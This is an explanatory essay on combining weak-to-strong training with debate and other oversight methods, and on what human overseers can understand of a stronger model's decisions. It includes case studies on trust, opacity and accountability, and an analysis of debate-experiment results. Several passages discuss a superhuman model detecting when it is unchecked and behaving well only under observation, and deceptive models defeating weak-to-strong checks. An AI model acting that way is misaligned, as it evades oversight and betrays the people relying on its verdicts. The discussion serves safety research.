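# Combining weak-to-strong training with debate, step checking and interpretability: what human overseers come to understand

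## Weak-to-strong training and the proposals to combine it with human checks

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a capable AI model on labels from a less accurate supervisor, in the hope that the model will end up more accurate than that supervisor. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it in December 2023 to study, on a small scale, a problem they expected later, when people would have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. At the time, developers steered models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater could reliably judge safe or dangerous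 to run.

Weak-to-strong training is meant only to make a model accurate, so a person whose labels trained a very successful model may not understand any of its answers. Several researchers have therefore proposed combining it with a second method that keeps people involved, such as debate between models, supervision of individual reasoning steps, training on problems easy enough for people to grade, or inspection of a model's internal states. It is an open question whether these combinations help people understand a model's answers or, at best, give them reasons to trust answers they do not understand.

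### The procedure and its score

Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned it on correct labels for a task, then had this weak supervisor label examples it had not seen. Its predictions, including the mistakes, are the weak labels. The researchers fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone, and a fresh copy of the large model on the correct labels. The performance of this second copy, the ceiling model, is an estimate of how well the large model could do the task if good labels were available.

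The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that weak supervision closes:

PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy)

In an invented example, the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the strong model trained on its labels answers 75%, and the ceiling model answers 85%. The strong model closes 15 points of the 25-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

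The score does not show a human overseer which of the strong model's answers are right. Suppose the invented case consists of a hundred yes-or-no questions. The gain of 15 might come from 20 questions that only the strong model gets right, minus 5 that only the supervisor gets right. A human supervisor would see 25 disagreements and could not tell which 5 the model got wrong. The supervisor could not compute the PGR either, because the formula needs correct labels, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge nobody will have for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Every PGR in the literature therefore comes from a task whose answers somebody already knew.

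### What the 2023 experiments found

The original experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Those models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

On 22 language datasets, covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor. The training objective rewarded only agreement with those labels. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the objective reinforces the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Where the two models were close in size, it helped little or did some harm.

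Weak-to-strong training worked less well on chess puzzles. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the strong model grew. Using a series of gradually larger models, each labelling data for the next, improved the results.

The worst results came from reward modelling. A reward model scores outputs so that another model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones, and developers normally train it on human comparisons between answers. With OpenAI's own ChatGPT comparison data, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This is a problem for combined schemes because many of them need a reward model. The difficulty is probably not specific to OpenAI's models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference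 dataset and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Automated research agents later recovered 97% with the same pair of small models.

### Why success requires no human understanding

Burns and colleagues propose that a strong model can outdo the weak teacher it is trained to copy because pretraining has already given it good internal representations of the task. Under this explanation, called the elicitation hypothesis, the weak labels only show the model which of its abilities the trainer wants, rather than teaching it the task. Burns and colleagues also suggest that a model that can write complicated code should represent whether the code does what the user asked. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a critical essay that shares its title with their paper, compares the strong model to a student with a textbook full of typos. The student considers only grammatical sentences and cannot predict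 the typos, and so learns something close to the corrected text.

Burns and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on weak labels, which contain errors, made the right answer easier to read from its internal activations. They tested this with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a property from those activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels.

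Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the hypothesis another way, by varying how much pretraining the strong model had received. They took 471 checkpoints of two openly released models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and trained each on labels from a much smaller model in the same family. The tasks were judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest checkpoints, roughly the first fifteen for Pythia, showed no weak-to-strong generalization. Gains appeared as pretraining went on and then levelled off. The researchers also measured how accurately a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the model before any weak training. Probe accuracy correlated with success, with an R² of about 0.90 in one setting, and predicted it better than pretraining loss did. The correlation is only suggestive, because many things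 improve together during pretraining.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that a two-layer network, which is much simpler than a large language model, can find the right feature from a weak teacher's outputs if pretraining has already narrowed the search to the right region. Experiments on synthetic data confirmed this. The result shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that large language models rely on it.

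The most telling evidence that a strong model's ability does not come from its weak teacher's labels may be that the model can sometimes do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on labels it generates itself, without outside supervision. On three tasks, the method matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced human labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) keeps the weak supervisor but uses fewer of its labels. A classifier identifies the questions that the strong model can answer alone, and the model's own answers serve as the labels for those questions.

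On this account, the human contribution to a successful run is small. The supervisor's labels indicate a concept, however inaccurately, and the added accuracy comes from representations in the strong model that nobody has read. The supervisor never has to follow an argument or find out which of its labels were wrong. Asking the strong model to write out its reasoning would not necessarily fix this. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with scarce or noisy rewards, found that some models reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. Burns and colleagues say that strong benchmark performance will not justify the trust that high-stakes use demands, and that researchers also need to know when and why the method works.

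### Where a small model differs from a human

The 2023 paper names two respects in which its set-up is probably easier than the real problem.

Imitation saliency concerns how easily a model can copy its supervisor. Future models will very likely be good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. A model trained on human labels might then learn to predict what the labeller would say, which would fit the labels perfectly but never exceed human performance. The models of 2023 were not this familiar with the errors of smaller models, and larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. To see what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into each prompt as the opinion of someone asking for the model's view. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around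 0.8 to 0.046 with it. The test is deliberately extreme, but human supervision is easier to copy than small-model supervision.

Pretraining leakage is the concern that the strong model had already seen examples of the ability the weak labels were meant to draw out. Its pretraining text contained many examples of people doing the tasks competently, such as forum answers to science questions. Superhuman ability will have no such examples behind it and may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues offer a partial reply from computer vision. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise image models that had never seen a category label, and recovered about half the gap. The 2025 essay extends the concern, arguing that if weak-to-strong training works by steering a model toward the closest thing in its pretraining data, then the best human performance in that data is roughly the ceiling,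 and anything better would have to come from something else.

Both differences would make the published results too optimistic. Neither is settled, and the second is especially hard to test because a researcher needs correct answers to score the experiment.

### Helping the supervisor instead

Weak-to-strong training takes the supervisor's weakness as given, while scalable oversight covers methods that help a supervisor judge work it could not judge unaided. In these methods, one model criticises another's answer, two models argue opposite sides of a question, or an assistant breaks a large task into pieces small enough to check. They depend on some helpful structure in the problem, above all on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Where that structure is missing, they have little to offer, and generalization from weak labels becomes more attractive. Anthropic's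 *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" more broadly, for all work on aligning models smarter than people, including weak-to-strong training. The narrower sense is more useful here because a person can read a critique, a debate or a list of subtasks, but not a set of fine-tuned weights.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, listed eight ways to combine the two approaches in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), published the same month. He remarks that either approach would be enough alone if it worked perfectly, and he expects developers to use both, in a mix that depends on engineering details. The eight combinations seem to differ quite a bit in the point at which human judgement enters.

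| Where the human check enters | Combination | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Making the labels | Recursive reward modelling, then weak-to-strong training | Preferences between outputs, formed with an AI assistant's help |
| Making the labels | Debate, then weak-to-strong training | Verdicts on a set of debates |
| Making the labels | Task decomposition with a weak-to-strong reward model | Preferences that train the reward model for the smallest subtasks |
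| During training | Weak-to-strong training first, oversight second | Demonstrations or ratings, then oversight with the resulting model's help |
| During training | Oversight first, weak-to-strong training second | Assisted judgements before the final round of training |
| During training | Division of labour | Oversight wherever it is feasible, with generalization covering the rest |
| Validating the result | Weak-to-strong model as examiner | Labels from which the examiner learns |
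| Validating the result | Assisted inspection of the finished model | A search for problems in its behaviour |

A person who judges debates to produce training labels may learn a lot about the questions in those debates. The strong model trained on those labels then judges new debates, which nobody has to read, so any understanding the person gained is limited to the debates in the training set.

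In the middle group, the order in which the methods are applied matters more than Leike's short descriptions suggest. If weak-to-strong training comes last, it changes a model that people have already overseen, so their judgements apply only to the earlier version. The division of labour makes the gap in human oversight more explicit, because it leaves to generalization exactly those tasks that people cannot supervise.

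Both validation schemes rely on AI to check the finished system, though they sound the most reassuring. In one, people examine what the system does with the help of an AI assistant, which in Leike's version is the same model they are inspecting. In the other, no person looks at the finished system. An examiner trained on human labels grades it, so the grades depend on the same kind of generalization that people wanted to check.

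### The "leap of faith"

Leike dislikes that relying on weak-to-strong training for tasks people cannot evaluate requires a "leap of faith on generalization". People may have plenty of data from other settings, and an expensive check in a few rare cases, but on the task itself they would be trusting that the pattern holds. He also worries that a superhuman model would presumably recognise when nobody can check it, and that this would be the natural time to turn on its overseers. Tests on checkable tasks are poorly suited to revealing such a failure, because a model that can tell the two situations apart could behave well only when it can be checked.

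He would rather avoid the leap, but he still sees uses for the method: as a validation technique, as a way to get more from a limited supply of human judgements, or alongside other checks, enough of which might make it too difficult for a model to lie consistently. He also points out that nobody had yet studied how well a reward model trained on weak labels holds up when a second model is trained hard to score well on it. Much of his list depends on this untested question, and the results on reward modelling were poor.

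The fullest argument for combining scalable oversight with weak-to-strong training appeared in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. Both approaches address the problem of training a model whose work people have trouble evaluating. Scalable oversight improves the supervision signal, while weak-to-strong training improves what the model learns from a poor signal. A developer can do both, and the post's main author, who signs as Ansh, thinks researchers should treat them as a single research direction and compare every technique with competing techniques from the other approach. In one of the post's examples, a human rater asks a model to criticise both of its own answers, then chooses the better answer and states a degree of confidence. Only the confident choices are used to train the reward model. In another, a person divides a task among copies of a weak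 model, and a stronger model then learns to imitate the whole arrangement from labels with some noise added, in the hope that it will learn something more robust than mimicry.

Few people had tried this because a GPT-2-level model, though suitably weak as a supervisor, cannot follow instructions well enough to take part in a debate or use a critique.

The case for compatibility is persuasive for models that are not trying to deceive anyone, but Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could gain much confidence in weak-to-strong techniques for models that are. Ansh does not treat this problem as fatal. A commenter under the post is more pessimistic and expects that no weak-to-strong technique would do well in a test where a hostile team supplies models built to subvert it, whereas some scalable oversight techniques would. Ansh thinks such tests are too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods, because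 the hostile team may have to reshape a model's internals in ways that real deceptive models probably could not. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to treat weak-to-strong training and oversight as interchangeable parts of a combined scheme. When the models may be hostile, oversight would have to provide most of the assurance.

### The missing humans

In nearly all the experiments since 2023, the "human" is a small model. Anthropic says that the weak model stands in for humans, and Wen and colleagues used language models as both teacher and student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) also use a weak model in place of a human. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) does too, but its weak model supplies critiques instead of labels, and a stronger model uses them to revise its answers.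 Adding debate or process supervision (judgements of each reasoning step) remains a suggestion for future work.

There are sensible reasons to use weak models in place of human supervisors. Burns and colleagues list speed among the advantages, since no one has to recruit or wait for people. They also proposed checking the substitution, for instance by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models available, but such experiments have been scarce. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used human labels, but only as a baseline for comparison with its method. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that bias and differences in expertise among human annotators could distort its estimates of which labels to trust.

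Using a small model in place of human overseers may distort the results. Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with the same error rate but different patterns of errors, and found that generalization varied wildly. Human errors have their own pattern, so a small model's PGR is a doubtful guide to what human labels would achieve. The substitution is a bigger problem for studying understanding. An experimenter can count how many more of a small model's verdicts are correct when it reads a debate first, but has to ask actual people to learn whether they understand why the strong model answered as it did.

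## What it means to understand a strong model's decision

People are poor judges of their own understanding, so an experimenter cannot find out whether they understand a strong model's decision just by asking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil on how often people think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. Testing what people can do with their supposed understanding is more informative. "Understanding" also covers several achievements, and a person can have some without the others.

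In an invented case, an engineer at a bank receives a 400,000-line update to the bank's payment software, written by an AI system. She cannot review that much code, so a strong model reviews it and rejects it as unsafe. The rejection is correct because one routine skips the permission check whenever an account holder's name is longer than 64 characters, which would let an outsider move money out of those accounts. The engineer might have any of five things.

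| What the engineer has | In the example | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A correct verdict | She knows that the update is unsafe and blocks it | Any idea of what is wrong with it |
| A reason she can check | The model's explanation points to the skipped permission check, and a test confirms it | Knowledge of whether this fault led the model to reject the update |
| A faithful reason | The explanation states what actually produced the rejection | A way to tell whether it was a good reason |
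| The ability to predict the model's decisions | She can tell which altered versions of the update the model would reject | Knowledge of whether the model would be right |
| An understanding of why the oversight method works | She knows how developers trained and tested the model, why this should make its verdicts accurate, and where it is likely to fail | Any account of this particular rejection |

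The chicken-sexer, a stock example in philosophy, can tell the sex of a chick without being able to give any grounds. An overseer who has only a correct verdict is worse off, because she lacks even the skill to reach it herself.

To check the model's reason, she could open a test account with a 65-character name and try to take money from it without permission. If this works, she has shown that the update is unsafe, whatever led the model to reject it. But the model might have rejected the update because the comments in its code resembled those in malicious programs, and found the skipped check only when she asked for a justification. The reason it gave her would then be true and easy to check, but unfaithful.

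A faithful reason may be impossible for her to check. Perhaps the rejection did depend on how a dozen modules interact under heavy load, which she cannot reproduce. A faithful reason may also be a bad one. If the explanation correctly attributed the rejection to the comments, it would be faithful, but the verdict would appear to be correct only by luck.

Being able to predict the model's decisions is separate too. After seeing hundreds of them, she might predict that it will reject any program with comments of a certain kind, without knowing why. She could not predict all of its correct rejections without finding every fault herself, and then she would not need the model. But she can predict how it will respond to some changes to a program. If it rejected the update only because of the skipped check, it should accept the update once someone repairs the check, and deleting the comments should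 make no difference. She can also use these predictions to test whether a stated reason is faithful.

She could have all of this and know nothing about how developers trained the model, while the developers might understand the training method well without having seen the update.

### Understanding the program or understanding the model

The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as "cognitive control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one of her examples, the claim that people should give to charity because they have a duty to help those in great need. Someone could accept this claim on another person's word while only dimly grasping how its two parts connect. To understand it, they must be able to use that connection, for example to draw further conclusions. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, notes that epistemologists widely regard the abilities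 to construct explanations, draw conclusions and answer questions as part of understanding why. She denies that these abilities amount to practical know-how and thinks that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of ability. On either view, an experimenter has abilities to test.

By Hills's standard, the engineer understands the fault if she can predict the effect of raising the limit from 64 characters to 200 (fewer accounts would be exposed, but the fault would remain), or can spot the same mistake in a different routine. She does not yet understand it if she has only run a test that the model wrote and watched the money move.

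Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another this kind of understanding just by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat thought that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer the way knowledge of a train time does. Others reply that it sometimes does. If someone arrives late and says "traffic", a listener who already has the right concepts understands why at once. The engineer knows what a permission check is, so one sentence from the model may be enough for her. The same sentence would explain little to a director of the bank who has never written software. If a danger involved concepts that no human yet has, no short explanation would help anyone much.

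The engineer understands the program in this way, but she may still have no idea how the model reached its decision. Similarly, a driver can learn about the fuel from a gauge without knowing how the gauge works. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, makes a related distinction between understanding a model and using the model to understand something else. She argues that the main obstacle to using a neural network in the second way is "link uncertainty" rather than the network's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting what the model has picked up to the thing it is supposed to be about.

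Sullivan's evidence comes from comparing three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the network can help a physician explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Deep Patient, trained on the records of over 700,000 patients, predicts a wide range of diseases, but why many of them develop remains unclear. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test reveals little about the patient. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91%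 for men and 83% for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network relied partly on grooming and on conventions for profile pictures. According to Sullivan, it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

If she is right, the engineer can learn something from an opaque reviewer as long as security specialists already understand the type of fault it has found. If no specialist has recognised that type of fault, the model's rejection would be a hypothesis that somebody still had to investigate. This limit matters because people want strong models partly to find dangers they would miss themselves.

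Sullivan's argument also leaves open how the engineer could learn why the model rejected the update. Sullivan accepts that answering a question about how a model works requires knowing how it works, and an overseer who suspects that a model is hiding something is asking such a question. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan also argues that higher stakes call for both stronger outside validation and more transparency about the model itself.

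### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being the person is. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any group of people to follow in practice.

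Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, separate two ways a person can fail to know the steps. The person may lack access to them, or may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in the time available. The developers of the bank's neural network have complete access, since they can print out every weight and every intermediate calculation behind the rejection. But they could not survey all of this in a lifetime, and it is unclear what rule they would check each step against. Publishing a model's weights therefore gives outsiders access without making the process much less opaque to them. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers both definitions too narrow, so they may not capture everything people find opaque about computers.

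Essential opacity does not rule out any of the five things the engineer might have. Humphreys's standard requires knowledge of all the relevant steps, but a faithful reason can be a short summary that omits nearly all of them. A doctor can truthfully say that a patient fainted from low blood pressure without tracing every nerve signal. It is hard to confirm that a summary of the model's decision is faithful, because nobody can compare it with the whole process, so overseers have to rely on indirect tests, such as altering the update and seeing whether the verdict changes.

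### Trust without transparency

Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in trusting opaque computations. They start from process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's illustration, a good cup of espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from an unreliable one. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, even though they cannot survey its steps. They think much of this extends to other uses of computers, provided that suitable methods for establishing reliability exist.

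The case for applying this to strong models is serious. Suppose the model judges 99% of updates correctly and the engineer, working alone, judges 80% correctly. If she overrules the model whenever she cannot follow its reasons, she will often replace a correct verdict with a wrong one, so insisting on understanding would make the bank less safe. It would also be odd to insist on it only for AI, since scientists already depend on simulations that no one can follow step by step.

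People depend on each other in much the same way. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson also has good reason to believe the claim, even if they could never follow the expert's evidence. Refusing to defer would often be less rational. However, when the engineer relies on a human security consultant, other consultants can check the evidence. If a model is better than every human reviewer, there may be no person who has the evidence or could assess it. The engineer can still defer to the model on Hardwig's principle, but she needs some other reason to believe that its verdicts are well founded.

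This is why it matters who knows that the process is reliable. On Goldman's original view, the engineer's belief is justified if the model is reliable, even if nobody has evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to have reasons to think that the methods used to establish reliability are themselves reliable. In one of their examples, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated depends on a random number generator, and nobody should trust the simulation's results if the generator's output is not really random. People then need reasons to trust whatever they used to test the generator, and so on. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

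Their additional requirement separates justified trust from opaque trust. The engineer's trust in the model's verdict is justified if she has checked a good reason for the verdict, or if she can explain, with evidence, why the method supporting it is reliable in cases like this one. The evidence may come from an auditor whose work she has grounds to rely on. Her trust is opaque if she can neither check the reasons for an output nor say why the method supporting it works. Two engineers could rely on the same correct verdict, one with justified trust and the other with opaque trust. If the model began to fail, only the first would know what sort of case to worry about.

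### Track records where nobody can check

Whether people can check a model's work may depend on who they are and how much time they have. The engineer cannot check every verdict, but a team of specialists might be able to check a single verdict in three months. The bank could then pay specialists to audit a random sample. If they examined 300 verdicts and found no mistakes, the bank could be fairly confident that the model's error rate on such updates was below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes in 300 verdicts only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the specialists miss no mistakes and that future updates resemble the sampled ones. If both assumptions hold, the bank has good track-record evidence without anyone having to understand the verdicts outside the sample.

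The bank cannot do this for updates that no team could check. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability, and each is weaker for such updates.

Verification and validation are the strongest of the four for simulations. Verification establishes that a program correctly carries out the intended mathematics. Developers could verify the software that trained the model, but they couldn't verify what the model learned, because they have no exact specification of "unsafe". Validation compares results with real-world observations. The bank would discover a wrongly approved update if money went missing, though a hidden fault might go unused for years. It wouldn't find out which updates were wrongly rejected, because rejected updates never run. Developers could plant faults in long programs so that they knew the answer even where no reviewer could have found it, but the resulting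 record would cover only the kinds of fault that people had thought to plant.

Robustness analysis means looking for results on which different models agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented populations connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on the timing of the epidemic, although in the second, 5% to 10% more of the population fell ill. The agreement on timing counts as evidence because the simulations had substantially different structures, and a difference in parameters alone would not be enough. Two copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on different batches of weak labels, seem closer to a change of parameters, so their agreement about an update would add little evidence.

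Of the possible kinds of evidence, weak-to-strong research comes closest to offering a history of successful use. That history comes entirely from tasks with known answers, and Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has worked well in one domain may become unreliable in a completely different one. It is hard to say how different the uncheckable tasks are. If the model judges a million-line program the same way as a thousand-line program, its record on short programs is relevant. But if it can detect when nobody can check its work, as Leike feared, that record may be worthless in the cases that matter most.

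This leaves expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself. They acknowledge that climate science has to rely heavily on it because validation data are scarce. Climate science is a limited precedent, though, because climate scientists know the physics that goes into their simulations and can say what range of results would be plausible, while nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of what a strong model learns from weak labels. The elicitation hypothesis, that the labels draw out abilities the model already has, is a start toward one.

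Understanding why the oversight method works therefore matters more when the track record is thinner. The bank could rely on the model without that understanding if it had a good random audit, but without any audit, almost the only justification would be a well-supported explanation of why the method should keep working on harder programs.

### Who could answer for the decision

Even if a model is reliable, there may be nobody in a position to take responsibility for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) addresses this problem for autonomous weapons and extends its answer to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. It proposes two necessary conditions for human control. The tracking condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant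 facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the outcome of the system's operation can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Having someone present is not enough to satisfy them. A person may be "in the loop" and still have too little information or too few options to influence the result, like an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. If the bank requires the engineer to confirm every rejection but gives her only the word "unsafe", she is not much better able to influence the result than that operator.

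A correct verdict does not meet the tracing condition, because it gives her no information about what the model can do. If she can check the model's reason, she can answer for blocking this update, but she may not know how often the model approves unsafe ones. A faithful reason is more relevant to tracking. If it shows that the model reacted to the comments in the code, the model was not responding to the facts that made the update dangerous. Being able to predict the model's decisions comes closer to what tracing requires, particularly if she can predict where it will go wrong. Understanding why the oversight method works, including its limits, comes closest.

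None of the five includes the moral half of the condition. A developer might know exactly where the model fails but regard the bank's losses as the bank's problem, while a manager at the bank might accept full responsibility without having seen the error rates. If one person must have both kinds of understanding, the developer and the manager together do not satisfy the condition. The bank would have to give responsibility to someone who knows the model's limits, or teach the manager those limits.

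Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition concerns understanding a system, which a person can do without understanding each of its decisions. An aircraft engineer may know an autopilot's capabilities and failures well and still be unable to explain one small correction. The bank could meet the tracing condition in the same way, with one well-informed person responsible for a model that makes thousands of decisions nobody examines. But a developer whose program is rejected needs an explanation of what was wrong with it that they can check, and it would not help much to learn that somebody at the bank understands the model in general.

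A person can also understand many of a model's separate decisions without understanding the system as a whole. An engineer who confirmed that the model had a sound reason for every rejection could still miss that it lets through every fault of a certain type if she never looked at the approvals. For a strong model trained on weak labels, understanding the system is probably harder at present than understanding individual decisions. Until researchers know when and why weak-to-strong training works, a person who takes responsibility for such a model can have only a partial idea of its capabilities.

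## Debate transcripts as help for a weak supervisor

One combination on Leike's list is to have people judge debates between models and use their verdicts as labels for weak-to-strong training. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tested a version of this with small models in place of the people. They relied on Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 argument for debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If a strong model makes a false claim, a second copy of the model should be able to refute it in terms that a weaker reader can use.

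### From debate to label

The debaters are two copies of Qwen-14B, an openly released model with 14 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers randomly assign them opposite answers to defend, regardless of what either copy would have answered on its own. The debate lasts three turns, so the copy that opens also speaks last, and its opponent cannot respond. In the prompts for science questions, the first copy argues that a proposed answer is correct, the second argues that it is incorrect and lists flaws in the opening argument, and the first replies.

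The researchers then attach the transcripts to the questions and fine-tune four copies of a smaller model, Qwen-7B, to predict the correct answers, each with its own set of sampled debates. These four weak models predict answers to a new batch of questions with debate transcripts attached, and the average of their predictions becomes the label for each question. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the strong model, Qwen-14B, on the new questions and their labels, without the transcripts.

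This procedure needs correct answers for the first batch of questions, because the weak models use them to learn how to use a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) contrasts this with using debate as a training reward, where the weak judge stays frozen. The human equivalent would be practising on debates about questions with known answers before judging debates about questions that nobody can check.

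### What the percentages amount to

Lang and colleagues used four datasets, all converted to two-way choices. SciQ contains science exam questions, BoolQ yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA questions about everyday situations. AnthropicHH records which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The table gives the strong model's accuracy in per cent, with the PGR in brackets.

| Source of the labels | SciQ | CosmosQA | BoolQ | AnthropicHH |
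|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor's own accuracy, no debate | 90.0 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 |
| Plain weak-to-strong training | 91.5 (44.1) | 88.2 (30.4) | 88.0 (51.3) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Plain training with confidence loss | 91.4 (41.2) | 87.9 (17.4) | 88.2 (56.4) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Plain training with product loss | 91.6 (47.1) | 88.1 (26.1) | 88.1 (53.8) | 49.2 (20.0) |
| Consultancy | 91.5 (44.1) | 88.3 (34.8) | 87.8 (46.2) | 49.3 (25.0) |
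| Market-making | 91.6 (47.1) | 88.2 (30.4) | 87.6 (41.0) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Debate, one weak model | 91.7 (50.0) | 88.4 (39.1) | 88.2 (56.4) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Debate, four weak models sharing transcripts | 91.8 (52.9) | 88.4 (39.1) | 88.3 (59.0) | 49.7 (45.0) |
| Debate, four weak models with separate transcripts | 92.6 (76.5) | 88.8 (56.5) | 88.7 (69.2) | 50.2 (70.0) |
| Ceiling model, trained on correct labels | 93.4 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 50.8 |

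The full debate method came first on every dataset, but its high PGRs represent small gains because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was small. On SciQ, a PGR of 76.5% means that the strong model gained 2.6 of the 3.4 points available. Plain weak-to-strong training, without debates, gained 1.5 points, so debate added 1.1. On each of the other datasets, debate added 0.6 or 0.7 points to plain training.

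The gap was small because the two models were so similar. The researchers chose a 7B weak supervisor, half the size of the strong model, because GPT-2, the usual choice, cannot make much use of an argument. In their later work on selective weak-to-strong training, Lang and colleagues kept Qwen-14B as the strong model but returned to GPT-2 as one of the supervisors. On SciQ, GPT-2 scored 64.7% and the strong model it supervised scored 83.3%, with the same ceiling of 93.4%. The PGR was only 64.8%, but the gain was 18.6 points, about seven times the gain in the debate experiment.

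The AnthropicHH result is very weak evidence. Its PGR of 70% represents a gain of 1.4 points out of a possible 2.0, and every accuracy in the column lies between 48.8% and 50.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even the ceiling model had learned almost nothing from the correct labels, so there was hardly any ability to recover. Changing an accuracy by 0.1 points moves the PGR by five percentage points. For comparison, a model that guessed on 5,000 two-way questions would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. This is unfortunate, because AnthropicHH is the only one of the four datasets that resembles reward modelling, where weak-to-strong training did worst in 2023.

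Lang and colleagues call the improvements significant, but their tables have no error bars. The gains on the other three datasets are small but probably real, since they are all in the same direction.

Two rows of the table give results for alternatives to debate. In consultancy, a single copy of the strong model argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In market-making, a single copy argues against whichever answer the weak supervisor would have chosen. Neither was reliably better than plain training, and on BoolQ both were worse. Lang and colleagues admit that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since the weak model often hears only the case for the wrong answer. Both alternatives also ran for one turn instead of three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of having an opponent.

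### Did the weak models follow the arguments?

The arguments themselves seem to explain little of the gain from debate, because reading them barely improved a single weak model as a supervisor. Labels from one weak model that had read the transcripts improved on plain training by 0.2 points on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, and by nothing on AnthropicHH. Averaging four models that had read the same transcripts added at most another 0.2 points. Most of the gain, between 0.4 and 0.8 points, appeared only when each of the four models had read different debates.

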